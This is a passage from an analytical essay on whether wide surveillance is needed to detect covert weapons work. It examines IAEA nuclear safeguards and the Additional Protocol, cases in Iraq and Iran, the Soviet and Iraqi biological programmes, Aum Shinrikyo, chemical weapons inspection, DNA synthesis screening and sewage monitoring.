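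Even at a plant that hides nothing, material accountancy cannot reliably detect losses smaller than its measurement error. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent. The error is then 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity of 8 kg, so the theft of that quantity would not stand out in the annual figures. More frequent stocktaking helps, as do cameras and seals.

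The bigger weakness was that inspectors counted only what a state had declared, at agreed points in declared plants. The agreements allowed "special inspections" elsewhere, but before 1991 the agency had never used them to search for a hidden site.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and always found the declared uranium there. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave the agency far wider rights in Iraq, and inspectors found a secret programme that employed thousands of people. Its largest part relied on calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes by bending a beam of charged atoms with huge magnets. The United States had used calutrons for the Hiroshima bomb and then dropped them as wasteful, and few analysts expected anyone to revive them. In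 June 1991, a team photographed trucks driving away with the equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air.

The 1946 warning about unfamiliar factories had come true, although in this case the principle was out of fashion rather than new. Some of the undeclared work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq had also begun a crash effort in 1990 to make one bomb from its declared reactor fuel before the agency could react, and only the war stopped it.

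Iraq's accounts had been correct, but inspectors could learn very little from them about whether Iraq was building a bomb. The agency therefore began to look for signs that a state's declaration was incomplete, as well as checking that it was correct. This was a large change of purpose, but the failure in Iraq gives little support to the detection claim. Inspectors missed a vast industrial programme, part of it on a site they already visited. They needed the right to inspect more places and information about where to look.

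### What the Additional Protocol adds

The IAEA could make some of the changes under its existing agreements, but it needed new legal authority for others, according to its account of the reform. In May 1997 its Board of Governors approved a standard text for granting that authority. The text, *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1998, corrected edition), is an agreement that a state may add to its existing one.

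The first addition is a much longer declaration. A signatory must report research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it involves no nuclear material, as well as the use of every building on a nuclear site and its uranium mines. It names the places that manufacture certain equipment, such as the rotor tubes of enrichment centrifuges, and states how much they make. It reports exports of specialised nuclear equipment every three months and confirms imports if the agency asks. The declaration also covers the state's general plans for its fuel cycle over the next ten years (Congressional Research Service, 2017). The state has to make only a reasonable effort to find out about and report private enrichment research that the government neither funds nor authorises.

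The second addition is complementary access, the right to visit places outside the routine inspections. The agency may ask for it to check for undeclared activity or to resolve a question about the declaration. It normally gives at least 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already on a nuclear site and want to see another building there, two hours is enough, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). The agency can also name a location anywhere else in the country.

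The Protocol limits inspectors' powers in several ways. At a location that the state has not declared, they may at first take only environmental samples, and they may look around only if the samples don't resolve the question. A state that cannot give access may offer a neighbouring spot or another way to answer the agency's question. The agency must give its reasons for seeking access in writing, and it may not check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically". National law can add protection. The American statute, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the government to notify the owner or occupant in writing, and to get a warrant if that person refuses entry.

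Environmental sampling is the most powerful of the new tools. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so a particle with 60 per cent has been through an enrichment plant. Paper mills and smelters do not leave such particles, and scrubbing rarely removes them all. In 2003 Iran remodelled a workshop called Kalaye Electric before letting inspectors take samples, but they still found enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had come on imported second-hand centrifuge parts, and later analysis mostly supported this for the highly enriched ones. The traces exposed undeclared centrifuge work but did not show who had enriched the uranium.

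The Protocol also provides for sampling air, water and soil across whole regions. This would be the closest it comes to general monitoring, although it would cover territory rather than people. The agency may do this only if the Board approves the method, which the Board had still not done 25 years later.

Under managed access, a state may cover equipment, switch off screens or keep inspectors out of part of a room to protect commercial information or stop the spread of weapons knowledge. Inspectors must still be able to establish whether undeclared nuclear work is going on. Brazil, which has no Protocol, had a similar dispute with the IAEA in 2004 over its enrichment plant at Resende, where it had hidden the centrifuges behind panels. They agreed that inspectors would see the pipes and valves around the machines but not the machines in full. Inspectors can follow the uranium from the pipework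 without knowing how the rotor works.

### Who is monitored

The agency monitors governments, nuclear operators, uranium mines, fuel-cycle researchers and makers of listed equipment. It holds no records about the general population, and people who work outside these industries will almost certainly never meet an inspector. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the work in 2025 involved nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,000 samples, more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, more than 24,000 seals and nearly 1,400 cameras. The cameras average about seven per state across 191 states.

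The largest gap in safeguards is in the states that have nuclear weapons. The five that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers choose which civilian plants to open to inspection, and their versions of the Protocol are weaker than the standard text. The American version lets the government exclude any place for reasons of national security. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and accept inspection only of particular plants or materials. States that have promised not to build bombs therefore face the closest inspection.

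### The detection record

On the public record, the first lead to hidden nuclear work has usually come from outside the agency.

| Case | Where the lead came from | What inspectors added |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992 | The agency's own samples | Evidence that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared |
| Iran (Natanz), 2002 | An exiled opposition group | Confirmation of the enrichment plant and a history of the programme |
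| Libya, 2003 | American and British intelligence, and a seized shipment of centrifuge parts | Checks on the dismantling |
| South Korea, 2004 | The government's own disclosure under its new Protocol | The scale of some small enrichment and plutonium experiments |
| Syria, 2008 | American intelligence, after Israel had bombed the site | Uranium particles, and a finding in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor |
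| Iran (Turquzabad), 2018 | Documents that Israeli agents had stolen in Tehran | Uranium particles at a warehouse that Iran had already emptied |

South Korea is the best example of the Protocol working. The experiments had produced a fraction of a gram of enriched uranium, too little for any satellite or power meter to detect. The government disclosed them because the new declaration covered that kind of research and inspectors could now visit the laboratory. This works only with a state that would rather confess than risk discovery. No state that the agency has cleared of undeclared activity has later turned out to have a bomb programme. That is mildly encouraging, but a government planning such a programme would have good reason not to sign the Protocol.

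Better enrichment technology has also made hidden plants harder to find. The consultants of 1946 noted that enrichment plants were huge and used enormous amounts of power, but warned that this was "not a law of nature". Making one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units, the industry's measure of enrichment effort. A gaseous diffusion plant that made this much each year, using about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit, would draw a steady 1.4 megawatts. A centrifuge plant with the same output, using 100 kilowatt-hours per unit, would draw 57 kilowatts, a normal load for a supermarket. Inspectors cannot detect a plant that small by its heat or power use, so they have to rely on particles, the trade in rotor tubes and other special parts, and tips.

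Many of the tips come from intelligence services, which choose what to pass on and can be wrong. Before the Iraq war of 2003, the American and British governments said that Iraq had been trying to buy uranium in Africa. The agency examined the documents behind the claim and told the Security Council that they were not authentic. It also found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and Iraq had not. Inspectors had much better access by then than before 1991, when they missed a real programme.

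The known leads in nuclear cases came from exiles, satellites, a ship's cargo and a stolen archive. These are all targeted sources, so several discoveries did not depend on watching a whole population. A defender of the detection claim could still argue, with some justification, that nuclear control looks narrow only because somebody else does the spying. Intercepted communications may have helped in ways that intelligence services have never disclosed, so we cannot rule out that bulk collection contributed.

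### Did nuclear monitoring drift?

Since the 1970s, the agency's remit has widened from nuclear material in declared plants to include research, factories, trade and, if the agency has a reason, any location in the country. It still covers only nuclear work, and inspectors do not report tax evasion or drug laboratories to anyone. Governments negotiated the wider powers openly, and each state decides whether to accept them. States have faced some pressure to do so, since certain suppliers prefer customers with a Protocol and the Security Council has demanded that Iran apply one. Still, they have a choice that most domestic surveillance laws do not give the people they cover.

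The state-level concept is the change that comes closest to function creep, and it needed no new treaty. The agency used to apply standard criteria to each type of plant, so much of its effort went to countries with large civil nuclear industries, such as Japan and Canada. Under the state-level concept, it looks at a country as a whole, identifies the most plausible ways that country could get material for a bomb, and concentrates on those. The Hiroshima for Peace project reports that by June 2022 the agency had approved state-level plans for 133 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, 26 of which had no Additional Protocol.

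Russia led the opposition from 2012, with support from several developing countries. The critics asked who had authorised the change. They feared that judging each state individually would let officials treat some governments more leniently than others, and that unverified intelligence from a state's enemies would decide where inspectors went. In 2014 the agency's staff answered in a long document that the concept created no new rights or obligations, that they would use only information relevant to safeguards, and that a fixed list of objective factors would guide them. The member states' annual conference accepted this, although some critics were not fully satisfied.

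The staff were probably right about the law. But Koops defines function creep partly by a change in what a system does, and safeguards had moved from auditing plants to judging countries, under agreements that many states had signed with auditing in mind. His definition also requires that the change go unacknowledged, but governments argued about this one for two years. The change also reduced some monitoring, which is rare in the history of surveillance powers. The agency carries out fewer routine inspections where it is satisfied that a country has nothing hidden.

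States that refuse the Protocol object mainly to unfairness. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further commitments until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and Brazilian officials also want to protect their centrifuge design. Egypt has long objected to accepting more inspection while Israel stays outside the treaty. These complaints are reasonable, but they are not evidence that the Protocol is ineffective.

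Shimizu, in Japan's statement on the 2025 safeguards report, counted 140 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol in force in June 2026. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists 137 such states at the end of 2024, along with 47 that had only a comprehensive agreement and four that had neither. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines has since left the group of 47, and Guinea and Somalia have left the group of four, so 46 states should now have only a comprehensive agreement.

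After a state signs the Additional Protocol, the agency must still evaluate the state before drawing its strongest finding, the "broader conclusion". This finding is that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use, including any that the country might not have declared. The European Union (2026) told the Board in June that the agency had drawn it for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with a Protocol. For states without one, the agency can confirm only that the material they declared remained in peaceful use.

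Saudi Arabia may soon build a nuclear industry under the older rules. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, reports that a planned agreement with the United States leaves out the Protocol and does not bar enrichment. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, was content with the inspection terms. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* adds that inspectors could arrive with two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Short notice is useful there, but it would not have helped inspectors find the calutrons Iraq kept at undeclared sites.

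### Iran after the strikes

Iran shows what happens when a state withdraws its cooperation. It applied the Protocol provisionally from 2003 to 2006, and again for some years until February 2021, but never ratified it. Even while the Protocol applied, access could be slow. In January 2020 the agency asked to visit two undeclared locations, and Iran refused for months. Crisis Group recorded that, after an agreement that August, inspectors took samples at the first and arranged to visit the second. Access to the first had taken about seven months, although the Protocol's text specifies 24 hours' notice. The samples contained uranium particles, and the dispute about them is still unresolved.

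Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in September, but Iran declared the agreement over in November. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the Board dated 4 June, states that since then the agency had been able to inspect only the facilities at the Bushehr power station, out of the 22 nuclear facilities Iran has declared.

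The most worrying gap concerns Iran's uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it when the first attacks began, but cannot say where it is now. That amount contains at most 265 kg of uranium-235, over ten times the significant quantity. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. Since February 2021 the agency has also had no access to the workshops that make centrifuge parts, so it does not know how many centrifuges Iran has.

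After an interim peace accord in June 2026, Grossi said that it gave inspectors access, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let them in (Kelly, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). In September, Farrey told the Board on behalf of France, Germany, Britain and the United States that inspectors had seen no declared facility since June (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). The Board then voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, reportedly by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). By 19 November, Iran had still not opened the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

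Iran says its attackers caused the breakdown. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, quotes the country's ambassador to the agency as saying that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect. The argument has some force for the bombed plants, which no inspector could safely have entered during the attacks. It is much weaker for the period since, because the agency sees no remaining safety obstacle. It fails for the Protocol, which Iran had dropped more than four years before the attacks began.

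The strikes may do lasting damage to governments' willingness to declare their nuclear activities. Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Israel must have planned its campaign long before the declaration, so the declaration did not cause the attack. But other governments may still decide that telling inspectors where their plants are is dangerous, and safeguards would be hard to sustain without that information because they begin with declarations.

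More surveillance of ordinary Iranians would be a poor substitute for giving inspectors access. The agency already knows roughly how much uranium is missing from its accounts and where Iran kept it before the war. Grossi said in June that when inspectors returned, they would first check whether their seals were still intact.

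## Biological weapons: secret programmes and small laboratories

Nuclear inspectors can calculate how much of Iran's uranium is missing by balancing a plant's receipts against its shipments. This method is useless for bacteria and viruses because, unlike uranium, they reproduce. After thirty doublings, one cell becomes about a billion, even if the laboratory has received nothing more. Most of the other traces that inspectors rely on are also weak or missing in biology, so the detection claim is most likely to hold there.

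### Why covert biological work is hard to see

Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, notes that the machines and processes that make a medicine can also make a biological weapon, and that an observer cannot immediately tell which is being made. Vaccine factories grow dangerous organisms, hospitals keep them for diagnosis, and defence ministries study them to protect soldiers. A covert site can be small and use no more power than its neighbours. Swabs are less helpful than in nuclear inspections because a trace of a pathogen may come from a vaccine line, a research project or a sick cow, whereas a particle of highly enriched uranium has few possible origins.

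Around 1999, in a project called Bacchus, a team from a US defence agency bought commercial equipment, assembled a small plant in the Nevada desert and grew harmless bacteria. The project was partly a test of whether anyone would notice, and according to press accounts nobody did.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether a stock is legal depends largely on its owner's purpose. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan proposed international ownership to solve the same problem in atomic energy, but nobody could put the world's hospitals and vaccine makers under one owner.

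### How two state programmes came to light

The Convention came into force in 1975 without an inspectorate. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union, which was already breaking the treaty in 1975, had this veto.

Soviet leaders expanded their programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s they created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made real vaccines and medicines but also developed weapons. The armed forces ran their own institutes. By some estimates, the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak in the 1980s.

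In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed tainted meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but some respected American scientists found the meat story plausible. The cause remained disputed until a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson visited in 1992 and plotted where the victims had been on a single day. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and livestock had died further along the same line.

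Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, decisively exposed the Soviet programme when he defected to Britain in October 1989 and described an effort far larger than Western analysts had imagined. British and American leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it, and in January 1991 their experts toured four Biopreparat sites, where they saw test chambers that made little sense for vaccine work. A more senior defector, Ken Alibek, followed in 1992, and Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had existed. Russia never opened its military sites to the British and American experts.

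Seventeen years passed between the treaty's signature and Pasechnik's defection. If the workforce averaged 30,000, that is about half a million person-years of secret work for one decisive leak. At the same rate, a group of 20 people working for three years would have about a one in 8,000 chance of a similar leak. This understates the chance in a free country, because Soviet staff could not easily travel or talk to a journalist. But it does show how much the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know the secret.

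The case poses another problem for the detection claim, because the Soviet Union watched its own population about as thoroughly as any state of its time, and the secret police used that power to protect the programme. Whoever runs the state controls society-wide surveillance, so when the state itself is the violator, more surveillance makes the violation harder to find.

UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme through purchase records. After the Gulf War, they visited a plant called Al Hakam, which Iraq said made animal feed, and they could not prove otherwise. They then asked supplier countries what Iraq had bought. It had imported nearly 40 tonnes of nutrient for growing bacteria, many times what its hospitals could use, and could not account for a large part of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents. The next month, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, it admitted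 filling weapons with them. The inspectors needed the sales records of a few firms, but no data about ordinary Iraqis. The same method would be much weaker against a small group, because its order would look like any other laboratory's.

### What the police knew about Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented small group is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin, a chemical nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Aum had also tried for several years to make and spread biological agents, but had failed through its own mistakes.

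Police had reasons to investigate Aum long before the attack. In November 1989 a lawyer working against the cult disappeared with his wife and baby son, and there was an Aum badge in their flat. A few months later a member anonymously sent the police a map of where the child was buried, but the police searched and found nothing. In 1993, neighbours of an Aum building in Tokyo complained of a foul smell, which came from an attempt to spread anthrax. Local officials did not get inside or discover the cause.

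The evidence about sarin was much stronger. In June 1994 sarin killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto, where judges were about to rule in a land dispute involving Aum. Police at first suspected a local man who kept chemicals at home and whose wife was among the injured. In July, people living near Aum's main compound complained of fumes, and by November a police laboratory had found sarin residues in soil from the site. Police were also tracing chemical purchases to Aum's front companies. A national newspaper reported the soil finding on New Year's Day 1995. The police finally planned a large raid for 22 March, but Aum learned that a raid was coming and attacked two days earlier.

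Targeted investigation could very plausibly have prevented the subway attack. The police had a named suspect group, a known site, physical evidence and about four months to act. They lacked urgency and, to some extent, a legal basis, since making sarin was not in itself a crime in Japan until April 1995. Separate prefectural forces held different parts of the evidence, and officials were wary of moving against a registered religion. Surveillance of ordinary Japanese homes would not have fixed any of these problems.

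Nobody outside Aum identified its biological weapons work until after the arrests, even though the work had caused a public nuisance in the middle of Tokyo. Police could have found it by searching the cult's buildings over its other crimes, but that depends on a group committing other crimes. A careful group of five that had committed no murders would have given police much less to investigate.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Ivins died before any trial, and some scientists still doubt the case. If the FBI was right, the attacker belonged to the small group that targeted monitoring should cover most closely. Such monitoring is useful only if someone reads the records of the people it covers. A panel that reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records concluded in 2011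 that he should never have had access to anthrax.

### The verification protocol that failed

From 1995 to 2001 the Convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have created an inspectorate. Governments would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and some production plants. Inspectors would have visited a random selection of these sites, and could have investigated suspected violations elsewhere if the new organisation's council allowed it.

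The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, which ended the talks. It gave three main reasons. Visits to declared sites would not catch a government that cheated elsewhere. They might expose the trade secrets of American drug companies, for which a single strain can be extremely valuable. They might also reveal which threats American biodefence researchers feared and could not counter. Managed access, which nuclear inspectors use to protect secrets, partly addresses the worry about trade secrets, but an inspector who swabs a fermenter can leave with the product itself.

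The argument about cheating resembles the detection claim in that both hold that narrow inspection would miss covert work. American officials concluded that such inspection was not worth having, whereas a believer in the detection claim would conclude that it had to become much wider.

Both conclusions omit an effect the protocol would have had. An undeclared high-security laboratory would have been a violation whatever happened inside it, as a national uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan. Several Biopreparat institutes had high-security laboratories. The Soviet Union would have had to declare them and receive visitors, or hide large sites that satellites had already photographed. The declaration requirement would not have stopped a small laboratory that needed no special containment, but it would have made a programme of 60,000 people considerably harder to run.

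### The chemical comparison

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has most of what the biological treaty lacks. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), oversaw the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared weapons, which ended when the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in 2023. It also carries out up to 241 inspections a year among roughly 5,000 industrial plants. If it chose plants at random, a plant that misused its equipment for ten years would have about a 40 per cent chance of being inspected at least once in that time. In practice, the OPCW inspects riskier plants more often.

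Such inspections are feasible because chemical weapons leave better evidence than biological weapons do. An army needs tonnes of agent, the treaty lists the specific precursors, and chemicals do not multiply, so inspectors can compare a plant's purchases with its products. Like nuclear safeguards, this monitoring has stayed within its own field for almost thirty years.

The treaty also allows challenge inspections, in which any member can demand a visit to any place in another member's territory. The governing council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote. No government has asked for one. An inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite a similar demand in return, and the request might reveal an intelligence source. After Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm what the substance was, but did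 not demand access to Russian laboratories.

Routine inspection did not expose the Russian nerve agent programme. It also did not stop Syria from continuing to use chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. In both cases investigators worked mainly from samples and witnesses after an attack. A biological weapons inspectorate would probably do no better against a determined state, and a legal right to unlimited access would help little if governments were afraid to use it.

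### The working group and the American AI proposal

The biological treaty's members returned to verification only in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group's draft report proposes further talks on compliance and verification, but no inspectorate. It also proposes two standing mechanisms, one to review new science and one to help poorer countries use biology for peaceful purposes.

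On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise, because the United States had ended the earlier talks. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), an account by a disarmament specialist who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, describes what followed. The United States submitted no working paper. At a lunchtime event in Geneva that December, an American under secretary listed ways in which AI could help governments fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI.

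An AI system could search scientific papers, trade data and satellite images for signs of a hidden programme, and Fluegel mentions searching open sources as one possible use. This would require wide monitoring of published material, but not of private individuals. Software still cannot tell whether equipment with both peaceful and military uses is meant for weapons. Fluegel does not expect any AI tool to close the gap alone, and sees more value in the political attention.

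That attention has not yet produced an agreement. The group works by consensus, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification at the August 2026 session, while Iran and Russia had objected to other parts of the draft in recent sessions. By the end of that week, delegates had agreed on about 93.5 per cent of the text, at least informally. But the agreed paragraphs lapse if the whole report fails, and the remainder includes the most disputed points. One of these, according to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's commentary *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), is how far states may restrict exports that could help a weapons programme. The group has one more session, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before the treaty's members review it in 2027.

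### Screening DNA orders

While the diplomats argued, companies developed a way to monitor products. Laboratories can order synthetic DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want, which lets them obtain genes without handling the organism the genes came from. In principle, somebody could use this to rebuild a dangerous virus without having a sample. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace the first private precautions to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Suppliers had screening software by the mid-2000s, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

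DNA suppliers check whether the sequence ordered matches a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer is who they claim to be and has a good reason to want it. This screening covers only people who order DNA, a tiny and mostly professional part of the population, so false alarms are manageable. If a supplier handled 100,000 orders a year and wrongly flagged one in a hundred, its staff would have 1,000 orders to check, nearly all from customers with an employer and a project they could explain in an email.

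Nucleic acid synthesis screening has considerable gaps. It does not detect work with natural samples or unlisted harmful sequences, and it works only if the supplier takes part. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide.

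Tests have found weaknesses even among suppliers that do screen. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of a dangerous historical virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The fragments were harmless by themselves. In a 2025 study in *Science*, a team led by Microsoft used AI to redesign dangerous proteins on a computer and found that screening programs missed many of the new versions. After developers updated them, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work, though missing 3 per cent is still a lot if a single success would be intolerable.

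Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set goals for 2030: more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep outsiders unsure which suppliers are lax. Suppose 80 per cent of suppliers screen and each of these catches nine in ten dangerous orders. A buyer who chose a supplier at random would have a 72 per cent chance of being caught at the first attempt, while one who knew which suppliers did not screen would have almost no chance of being caught.

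### Checking a sequence without reading it

Customers worry that screening will expose valuable research, and security officials worry that a published list of dangerous sequences would help attackers choose what to make. SecureDNA, a free screening system run by a Swiss foundation, uses cryptography to address both concerns.

The supplier's computer cuts the order into short pieces and turns each piece into a number, h. It raises h to a secret random power, r, and sends the result to a set of key servers. The servers raise this to their own secret power, k, and send back h^(rk). The supplier's computer removes r to get h^k. A database then compares h^k with its values for the hazard list, which were transformed in the same way. Nobody can feasibly work out k from h^k.

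The key servers never receive h itself, because r masks it. The database operator sees only transformed numbers, and no single key server holds the whole of k, so one corrupt operator cannot read either the orders or the list. The supplier learns whether the order matches a hazard. This is a working example of structured transparency, which makes it much better evidence that the idea is practical than a thought experiment about cameras.

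The cryptography cannot improve the hazard list, reveal a customer's motives or make a supplier use the system. People still have to decide what goes on the list, and outsiders cannot easily notice if a later operator adds sequences for another purpose, such as protecting a company's patents, because they cannot read it. The design prevents such additions less well than it protects privacy, so independent auditors would have to check for them.

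### What the law requires in 2026

The United States has moved furthest, but through conditions on research grants. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life science to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders and customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a government standards agency will test the screening software, which sends flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Researchers who break the rules can lose funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

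The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Someone planning an attack is also unlikely to apply for a grant. The policy protects against such a person only if suppliers screen every customer because doing so is simpler. Many may do this, but a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening.

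Congress could close this gap. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the U.S. Senate in January, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for the industry. The House has its own bill. Large American suppliers support a law for the whole market because they already pay for screening and compete with firms that do not.

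Britain has relied on guidance from October 2024, which asks suppliers to screen but does not require them to. The European Commission proposed binding duties for suppliers in its Biotech Act of December 2025, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, think that American rules could spread abroad anyway, because foreign suppliers want American customers. That is plausible for large exporters, but it does little about small firms that sell only at home.

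The eight years of records that sellers keep are the part of the American policy most open to being used for other purposes. They will show which laboratory bought which sequence, and would interest patent lawyers, foreign intelligence services and police investigating something else. But they cover only a specialised purchase, so a government that misused them would learn nothing about most of its citizens.

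### Watching sewage

Wastewater monitoring covers far more people than screening does, but it identifies almost none of them. Technicians test sewage at a treatment plant for genetic material from pathogens that infected people shed. In 2022 this method detected poliovirus circulating in London. Most programmes test for a list of known diseases, but some laboratories now sequence whatever genetic material is in the sample, which could reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for.

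Sewage monitoring misses people whose homes are not connected to a sewer, as well as diseases that leave little trace in sewage. More importantly, it cannot find a weapons programme, because nothing reaches the sewer until people are ill. It is useful because it can detect an outbreak earlier. If infections double every three days, an alarm that comes twelve days earlier comes when the outbreak is one-sixteenth of the size.

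Sewage monitoring is literally society-wide surveillance, but a pooled sample from 100,000 people provides information about the city and practically none about any one resident. That protection weakens when samples are taken closer to individual buildings, because each one covers fewer people. In 2020 the University of Arizona found traces of the coronavirus in the sewage of one student residence, tested everyone inside and found two infected people. Drug researchers have measured cocaine in European sewage for years, and police in the Chinese city of Zhongshan have used sewage data to help track down a drug manufacturer. These uses give the drift claim some support. Rules setting a minimum population for each sample would limit the risk far more than a promise to look only for diseases.

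### If the chokepoint disappears

Order screening works because most laboratories buy DNA from specialised firms, but benchtop synthesisers let them make it themselves. The new American policy requires these machines to refuse any job that approved software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This moves the checkpoint from the supplier to the machine. But *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays a *Science* report in which Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rule applies to new machines. Many older ones are already in laboratories, and the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back.

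AI further weakens the chokepoint because it can design sequences that resemble nothing on a hazard list. At the August meeting in Geneva, the chair of the working group mentioned reports that AI had designed viruses previously unseen in nature. AI can also advise people who lack training, which increases the number of capable actors, and controls on DNA sales do not affect that number.

Some AI companies use software to scan their users' conversations and block help with biological weapons. This could recreate a chokepoint at the model, but it covers every user, so it is much closer to society-wide surveillance than checking DNA orders is. It also can't cover models that people download and run on their own computers. If the threat of biological weapons ever leads governments to watch everyone, they seem more likely to do it by scanning AI conversations than by putting cameras in homes.

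The main reply builds on Tabarrok's point about antidotes, that better defences let society survive more of the attempts that monitoring misses. If monitoring stops 99 per cent of attempts and the rest all become catastrophes, one attempt in a hundred succeeds. The result is the same if monitoring stops only 90 per cent, but vaccines, masks, clean indoor air and prepared hospitals contain nine in ten of the remaining releases. Going from 90 to 99 per cent detection might require very intrusive surveillance, while the defences threaten nobody's privacy and also work against natural epidemics. Gronvall calls screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats screening as one part of a system that includes disease monitoring, tracing the source of an attack, and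 recovery.

The calculation assumes that defences work equally well against whatever gets past the monitors. If a capable attacker chose a pathogen with the defences in mind, as one might, the two figures could not simply be multiplied. Vaccines also take time. The first widely authorised coronavirus vaccines came about eleven months after the genome was published in 2020, which was a record. Until a vaccine arrives, containment depends on equipment that governments have to buy before they need it. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who helped found SecureDNA, welcomed the November policy on the modest ground that it will make misuse harder. Against an attacker working alone with ordinary equipment and no criminal record, monitoring short of constant observation may be able to do no more than that.

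## Counterterrorism powers after September 2001

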